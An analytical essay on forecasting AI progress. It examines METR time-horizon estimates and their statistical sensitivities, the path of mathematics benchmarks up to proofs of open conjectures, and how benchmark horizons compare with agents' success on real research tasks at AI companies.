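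Faisal reports a working week, which is well above the January median and about equal to January's upper figure of 40 hours. It is also far below 100 hours, so the March guess may have been an overcorrection. Three doublings, one every four months, would have taken Opus 4.5's five hours to 40 hours in November 2026. The recent trend was therefore the better guide, though in January it was based on only a couple of years of models.

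When a model solves most of the longest tasks in a set, it fails too rarely to show clearly where its success rate drops below 50%, so the margin of error grows very wide. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The tasks were close to the limit of what they could measure, and the longest horizons were partly extrapolated from shorter tasks.

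### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

A model's estimated success on long tasks depends partly on its results on very short ones. METR's Alexander Barry showed this in March 2026 by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Although this only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

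This happens because of how METR fits the curve. Each result adds a penalty equal to −ln of the probability that the curve gave it, as in a language model's loss. A steep curve might give a strong model only a 0.3% chance of failing a one-minute task, so one such failure adds a penalty of 5.8. If a flatter curve gives a 2% chance of failure, the penalty is only 3.9. The best-fitting curve is therefore flatter when a model occasionally fails easy tasks. Flattening tilts the curve around the middle of the data, which moves the 80% point towards shorter tasks and the 50% point towards longer ones.

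The distortion is larger in forecasts for longer tasks. The real results imply that Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. The curve through those two points gives it about a 17% chance of completing a task that takes a month. The curve through the altered results gives about 6%, so the failures on tasks that take minutes nearly triple the forecast.

Failures on long tasks can instead lower the estimated horizon. The blogger shash42, in *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, although METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had solved no tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the curve. The blogger also objected that people were drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 tasks.

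Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, to allow for an occasional slip on a trivial task. Others used curves with thicker tails or gave every model the same slope. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Barry then left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and forecast the results on the family left out. The shared slope predicted best, so letting each model have its own slope seems to add more noise than information.

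The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the tasks were public, and removing them cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from the public machine learning research problems. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. A few tasks that a new model happens to do well on can therefore add hours to its horizon.

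Errors in the human times are another problem for the longest tasks. Barry estimated that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's guesses are within a factor of four. METR has therefore often overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest. One attempt to correct for this lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

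### Tenfold steps of different sizes

A time horizon is easy to understand because it is measured in hours, but doubling it does not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to how long the task takes humans.

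The average difficulty of tasks for models rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A small improvement can therefore take a model through this whole range, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their approach by forecasting results on task families they had left out of the fit. On all twelve of their accuracy measures, it beat METR's curve with a shared slope, the version that had done best in Barry's comparison. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. For most individual models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

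They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, the points matched METR's original chart almost exactly after a change of scale. METR's simpler method may therefore track ability well even where its figures in minutes are misleading. A forecaster can use the chart to compare overall rates of progress, but should not treat the rise from minutes to half an hour as evidence of how fast the next tenfold increase will come.

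The flat stretch also shows what could go wrong beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for new, longer tasks to keep the same relationship between human time and difficulty. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for models, a small improvement in the models could raise horizons sharply. Horizons could instead stall while models continue to improve, if difficulty rises steeply with task length.

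### Testing for a constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the constant-error formula from the long puzzles might also describe METR's data. Each minute a task takes a human would then carry the same risk of failure. The 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon, but METR's estimates put it at about 20% on average and about 10% for Opus 4.6. Success therefore appears to fall more slowly with task length than a constant risk would imply.

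Gus Hamilton fitted a more general curve to these data, which engineers use to describe how machines fail. This Weibull curve can be written as

P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the risk is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. An 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon corresponds to a k of about 0.7. These are the forecasts from three curves for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour:

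| Task length | METR's logistic curve | Constant risk | Weibull curve, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 25% | 32% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 40 hours | 4% | Almost 0% | 0.01% |

In Barry's comparison, the Weibull curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting about as well as METR's usual curve. The two curves are nearly the same for tasks of up to two hours, but at 40 hours one gives a success rate hundreds of times higher than the other. Testers therefore cannot use a curve fitted to tasks of a few hours to tell when a model will begin to complete week-long tasks, even rarely.

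Risk can fall even if models do not become more reliable as they work, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that the risk is constant within each task, but that a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 60% on one-hour tasks. On four-hour tasks it is 33%, since the model completes 66% of the easier kind and 1% of the harder kind. A forecaster who applied the constant-error formula to the one-hour average would predict 0.6^4, or 13%.

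METR's data do show large differences between tasks of the same length. One example is GPT-5's split between tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved. Nguyen and Fithian also found that all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way for 83% of the combinations of model and task, compared with the about 60% expected if human time alone set the chance of success.

Slips on easy tasks may partly explain why the risk of failure appears not to be constant. When Barry counted Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, its 50% horizon was only about four times its 80% horizon, close to the factor of three that a constant risk implies.

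### Growth rates hold up better than hours

Errors in human timing affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in November 2026, allowing for tasks with only a few timed attempts, tasks with no successful ones, and METR's omission of failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

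The horizons themselves moved much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who give up would often have needed longer than those who finish. If the people timed were consistently faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error in the human times changes the doubling time if it grows with task length, but not if it multiplies every time by the same factor, which shifts all the horizons equally. An error that grows with length could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this had happened. Suppose that horizons seem to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, which is four doublings of three months each. If the later figure should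 have been 32 hours, there were five doublings of 2.4 months each.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems and found a doubling time of about five months. GPT-4 had a horizon of 24 minutes on those problems, compared with 4 minutes on METR's tasks, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 38 hours, compared with 12 hours. Both benchmarks show rapid exponential growth, but their estimates of the length of task these models could do differ by a factor of three or more.

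Both benchmarks consist of technical problems that a program can score. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have focused their training. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources and changing conditions. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, though their scores rose at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. METR's November update found models weaker on tasks that need judgement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside AI companies are many times shorter than METR's chart suggests.

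Human time may also stop being a useful measure of difficulty for very long projects. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra points out that large software projects are partly like this. Several programmers cannot usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but a team can divide a month's work and almost always divides a project that takes years. If agents can do any 80-hour task, delegate work and keep good records, they might make steady progress on projects of any size, and the horizon would no longer limit them. Cotra expects this to work for a surprisingly large class of projects but probably not for all, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who do not know the whole might itself be a two-month task.

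## Mathematics from school problems to open conjectures

In mathematics, researchers can check forecasts over a much wider range of difficulty than METR's software tasks cover. Language models still failed most school word problems in 2021, but in 2026 they helped to prove conjectures that had been open for more than a century. At each stage, researchers can test whether scores on one set of problems forecast scores on the next, harder set.

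### Seven sets of problems

GSM8K's word problems are the easiest, followed by MATH's competition problems and the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's best high-school students must write full proofs for six problems. FrontierMath consists of original research-style problems whose answers a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a researcher in the right field would need several hours for a typical problem and days for the hardest. Tier 4 contains the 43 most difficult problems, and Tiers 1 to 3 contain the other 295.

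The next level is problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 such problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones that seemed important and difficult.

| Problems | An early score well above the floor | A score at or near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
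| GSM8K | 55%, GPT-3 with a grader, October 2021 | 92%, GPT-4, March 2023 |
| MATH | 50%, Google's Minerva, June 2022 | 95%, OpenAI's o1, September 2024 |
| AIME | 74%, o1, September 2024 | 97%, OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points, Google DeepMind, July 2024 | 35 of 42 points (gold), Google DeepMind and OpenAI, July 2025 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 25%, o3, December 2024 | 87%, Claude Fable 5, summer 2026 |
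| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 31%, GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 98%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| 68 open Erdős problems | 25%, all solvers together, October 2026 | Not reached |

Claude Fable 5's score comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and GPT-6 Astra's comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last row counts the 17 problems that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed as solved by 29 October, with or without AI.

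By the time models scored near the maximum on one problem set, they were usually already scoring well above the minimum on the next, harder one. Minerva solved half of MATH nine months before GPT-4 reached 92% on GSM8K. A single model, o1, came close to the maximum on MATH and scored well above the minimum on the AIME, and o3 then repeated this pattern with the AIME and FrontierMath. A forecaster who waited for an easy test to saturate before considering the harder one would have had no lead time.

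The delays between the early scores follow no pattern a forecaster could have used. They were about 8 months from GSM8K to MATH, 27 from MATH to the AIME, 3 from the AIME to FrontierMath, 13 more to Tier 4 and 9 more to the Erdős problems. The irregularity is partly due to when people wrote the tests, since FrontierMath was only a month old when o3 scored 25% on it. The amount of computing power also matters. Ten months after OpenAI announced the o3 score, the best single run Epoch AI had seen scored only 29%.

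### What forecasters expected

In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions) about AI progress, among other things. The outcomes are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Subject experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score that models reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
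| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and their forecasts for the Olympiad were further off than those for MATH. They could extend the trend in earlier MATH scores, but no AI system had an Olympiad score, so they had to guess how much harder its problems were. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of those questions were about energy, weapons and disease, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the gold medal.

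Forecasts for FrontierMath started from scores above the floor and were more accurate. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* tried to predict later performance by counting rare successes, much as Hu and colleagues did with PassUntil. GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1 to 3 in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The gain shrank with each doubling of the number of runs, from 5.4 points for the first to 1.5 for the last, so Epoch AI guessed that more runs would never take GPT-5 past 50%. All the models it had tested had together solved 57%, and it estimated their combined limit at 70%.

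Epoch AI had separately projected that a model would score 70% in the first half of 2026. The repeated runs made this plausible, because new models could get most of the way to 70% just by reliably solving problems that some model had already solved. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in the summer, so the projection was off by a few months at most.

Repeated runs are a weaker guide to the problems that no model solved. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten such problems, and it solved none of them. These failures rule out little, as Epoch AI's own example shows. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It would solve the problem on average once in 1,024 attempts, and would have only a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 132 attempts. If the next model got each step right 90% of the time, it would solve the same problem on 35% of its attempts.

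The test also contained errors. In October 2025 Epoch AI thought up to 10% of the problems might be affected, but the new version it released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. The other 58% had no known errors, which is close to the 57% that at least one model had solved. This could be a coincidence, since some of the errors may not have affected the answers. But some of the problems that seemed too hard for the models probably had wrong answers in the key, and part of the later rise in scores must come from the corrections.

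Other forecasts for FrontierMath were too cautious. When GPT-5.4 Pro held the record at 50%, the test's makers expected saturation in the next year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, but it took only months. GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. Traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had at one point given a 4% chance that the best score at the end of 2026 would be 90% or more, and a 57% chance that it would be between 60% and 80%.

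This record fits an argument Erdil (2025) made in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, before most of these results. Erdil argued that extending a trend is often reliable for tasks that models can already do to some degree, but works badly for tasks they cannot do at all. Erdil instead proposes reasoning from a task's inherent difficulty, for instance from how much computation the human brain needs for it, though this gives only rough answers. Erdil estimated a chance of at least 10% that AI would reach human level by 2030.

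Progress in mathematics has also changed forecasts about other subjects. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, a model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward.

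Patel followed AI closely throughout and had access to all the earlier scores, but changed position only in the last three months. This suggests that the progress was harder to foresee than it looks when listed this way. The forecast also depends on success in mathematics carrying over to AI research, and it carries over imperfectly even to programming. In September, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software engineering index.

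### From test problems to open ones

AI's first contributions to open problems were small. In 2025 mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. When Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* team released a set of unsolved problems in January 2026, it thought AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. Within months an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites that result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics, though as of July even the best contributions had applied known techniques.

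FrontierMath scores were a poor guide to which models could solve Erdős problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, while GPT-6 Astra scored 98% and solved two. The Rasch model can fit these results, but nobody could have calculated the difficulty gap it needs before Astra attempted the Erdős problems. Astra's two scores put them about 7.4 units above Tier 4. With that gap, a model that scored 88% on Tier 4 would be expected to solve 0.5% of them, or about a third of a problem.

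The zeros and the 3% also depend on the rules of the test. Each model had one attempt and a $300 budget per problem, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. The unit distance proof is 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. When Epoch AI gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the problems, and for three of them every successful attempt cost more than $300.

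Other solvers soon solved many more of the problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that the model had tried. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model's success rate was about 9%. The release included many of the 17 Erdős solutions. A forecaster looking at five models' scores on 1 September, four of them zero, would hardly have expected a quarter of the list to be solved within two months.

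The same internal model had already settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize question of whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AI agents reached the result on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started.

The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. This 1859 conjecture states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove it, but raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago." In October, AI proved a weaker version, the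 quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states only that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts have worked through that proof.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the proof is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together. Scientific American's verdict in August may have been fair about the mathematics,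 but it didn't help predict when a proof would come, because mostly the solvers' ability changed over the next three months.

### Slips on easy problems

A model can score high on an easy test and still fail problems of the same kind. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o still got 94.9% right. The researchers then added irrelevant remarks. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. With such remarks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell to 77.4%.

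These slips were real, but they were a bad guide to the hardest problems that models would soon solve. Models won gold at the Olympiad nine months later. Some readers had taken the slips as evidence that language models cannot really reason, and a forecaster who agreed would have expected little from the models on harder problems.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found the reverse problem in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in Nature. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging data. Larger and more heavily trained models improved on the hard items, but people could not count on them to be right at any level of difficulty. These models also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead.

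Zhou and colleagues' results conflict with the Rasch model. If an AI model's success rate on hard items rises from 10% to 40%, its odds of success have grown sixfold. The Rasch model predicts the same growth in odds on easy items, which would raise a 95% success rate to 99%. Zhou and colleagues saw gains on hard items without near-perfect scores on easy ones. A formula that includes a small fixed rate of slips, like the one Barry tried on METR's data, would describe such AI models better.

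The models in both studies are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In 2025, irrelevant mathematics still lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy at counting two pieces of fruit. On the elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues used in 2026, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly on all sixteen attempts was 29.4 points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so it was at most 70.6%. A model from the generation that is proving open conjectures can therefore still sometimes get children's questions wrong.

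### Why mathematics moved so fast

Mathematical answers are easy to check, which has mattered more for training than for testing, because reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise right answers. For MATH or the AIME, a program only has to compare two numbers. For proofs, it can use Lean, even where no human knows the answer. Soon after the first reasoning models appeared, Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* predicted for this reason that AI would become superhuman at abstract tasks with easily checked answers, and only at those. Patel concedes that progress has been fastest in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples, rather than in building new theories.

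Scores on an easy benchmark could not have shown what this training would do. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 95.2% and o1-preview, which had the new training, scored 94.9%. On the harder AIME, GPT-4o scored about 12% and o1-preview about 45%. But a forecaster could have noticed that GSM8K has an answer key, so a program can mark its problems. If a program can also mark hard problems, developers can train on both.

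Models also began to use far more computation on each problem. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a grader chose among 1,000 answers. By October 2026, the average result in OpenAI's release took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, whereas Epoch AI's standard set-up for FrontierMath limits a model to 1 million. A GSM8K problem takes a few hundred tokens, and using more doesn't improve the result if the model already gets it right.

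## From checkable tests to real research work

AI research gives slower and less certain feedback than mathematics. A program can check a proof, but testing a new training method may take weeks of costly experiments, and no program can determine whether a research question was worth asking. The forecast here uses success on checkable tasks, which is easy to measure, to predict success at the harder task of doing research inside AI companies. It matters because AI that could do this research might speed up the development of its successors.

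### What agents finish at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. Using a method OpenAI had described in a September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so this sample of real work probably still over-represents tasks that are easy to check.

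The November report used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that fails by this standard may still finish the task after one correction. In the September report, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

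Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. The odds of success were 11 times higher for monitoring. In October, moving from the shorter to the longer band, which doubles task length, cut the odds by 37%. At that rate, a task would have to become about 40 times longer to lower the odds as much as switching from monitoring to serving models did. Monitoring tasks could be shorter, which may explain some of the difference. But agents did worse on the programming tasks, even though tests can catch many programming errors, so checkability alone does not explain which tasks are hard for agents.

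OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March does not measure improvement in the models alone. For example, suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, with coding making up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%. Monitoring was one of the kinds of work that grew notably between January and August. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, if researchers trusted the agents more and gave them harder tasks of the same length. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same set of tasks.

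### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

The writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons from benchmarks, the lengths of task at which models reach a given success rate, are far too long for real research. Naam took internal results from OpenAI's November report and from Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the benchmark side, Naam estimated METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Naam also used AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. All the ratios are for 80% success:

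| Source of the longer horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The estimate in the last row is 26.7 hours, which puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

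OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. If METR's curve also describes these tasks, and each band is represented by its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the horizons are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and it hardly grew. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The conclusion that real-world progress is slow therefore depends on using the 80% horizon. That horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the data when it is estimated from only two success rates. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

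### How much of the gap is real

One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison, since its horizons are reconstructed rather than measured. This objection applies most strongly to the ratios of 133 and 177. METR's 80% horizons are typically about five times shorter than its 50% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours. Faisal reported a horizon of one working week, or 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. Dividing that by five gives an 80% horizon of eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ratios for matching models, 33 and 41, are therefore more believable.

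Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam used little of Anthropic's data because the company has not published comparable figures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February and 26% in August. But "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings. OpenAI's 46% measures something else, so the two figures do not show which company's agents are better.

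METR had access to much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This rate measures improvement on clearly defined benchmark tasks, so it cannot show whether that progress carries over to open-ended research.

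The third objection is that some tasks in the companies' samples may be impossible. METR's tasks mostly come with a time in which some person succeeded, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies elsewhere or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. Removing the impossible tasks from OpenAI's October results would change the horizons as follows:

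| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 12 if 20% of the tasks were impossible, and to 7 if 30% were. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tasks is impossible.

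METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently, which could matter as much. METR times people who are new to a task, and in Kwa and colleagues' comparison, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of its own researchers would need, a task it rates at one hour could take METR's newcomers five hours or more. If a fifth of the tasks are also impossible, a fivefold difference would reduce the ratio from 33 to about 2.5.

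The comparison is therefore good evidence that METR's hours don't show how long a task one can safely hand to an agent at work, though it is poor evidence of the size of the gap in ability, which could be from about twofold to more than thirtyfold. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also found that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and people disagree about why. Large differences between kinds of work are common in any case. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive images poorly.

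### Research that needs judgement

Tasks such as monitoring a training run require little choice about what to study. METR added tests of that kind of choice to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

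The evaluation-design results did improve. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet METR's bar without being useful. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero all year, just as exact-match scores can stay at zero while small models improve at arithmetic. The graded rating tracks progress better, though it depends on the opinions of a few people at one organisation.

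In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) later found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better at checkable tasks. The evidence came mainly from a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR still thought full automation of AI research was unlikely.

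Interviews at OpenAI suggest that agents are starting to contribute to research ideas as well as engineering. The Rundown AI reports that researchers there complained about their agents' judgement and said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. The researchers were recalling only a sample of ideas, and "helped" doesn't specify how much they contributed themselves.

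### A growing gap or a delay

Naam argues that AI performance on real work is falling further behind what one would expect from benchmarks. This is plausible because reinforcement learning depends on feedback, and developers can get far more automatic grades for code and proofs than expert opinions about research directions.

The opposing view is that AI performance on open-ended work improves in the same way as performance on checkable tasks, but some months later. Patel's forecast that the advances in mathematics will soon reach AI development is similar. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to open-ended work, and better models may also become better at judging it.

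The two views are easy to confuse because the gap in hours grows even when the delay is constant. If horizons double every four months on tests and real work is a year behind, agents might handle eight-hour tasks on tests and one-hour tasks at work. A year later, the figures would be 64 hours and eight. The gap would have grown from seven hours to 56, but the delay and the eightfold ratio would be the same. Telling the two views apart therefore requires checking whether the delay gets longer.

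OpenAI's figures give a first, rough answer. These are the 50% horizons calculated above, next to METR models with about the same horizon:

| OpenAI's agents on delegated tasks | METR model with a similar horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 51 minutes, March 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 50 minutes, February 2025 | 13 months |
| 2 hours 13 minutes, October 2026 | GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, August 2025 | 14 months |

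At 50% success, the delay barely changed. At 80%, it grew because OpenAI's horizon rose by only about three minutes in seven months while METR's continued to climb. The data therefore fit a roughly constant delay for tasks that agents have a fair chance of completing, and a widening gap for tasks where people need to rely on them. Changes in what researchers delegate could explain both findings.

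The next results should distinguish the two views more clearly. The best models in METR's tests reached horizons of about five hours in November 2025 and 12 hours in February 2026. If the delay stays at 14 months, OpenAI's agents should reach 12 hours at 50% success in April 2027. If their horizon instead keeps doubling every five months, it will be about five hours by then, and the delay will have grown.

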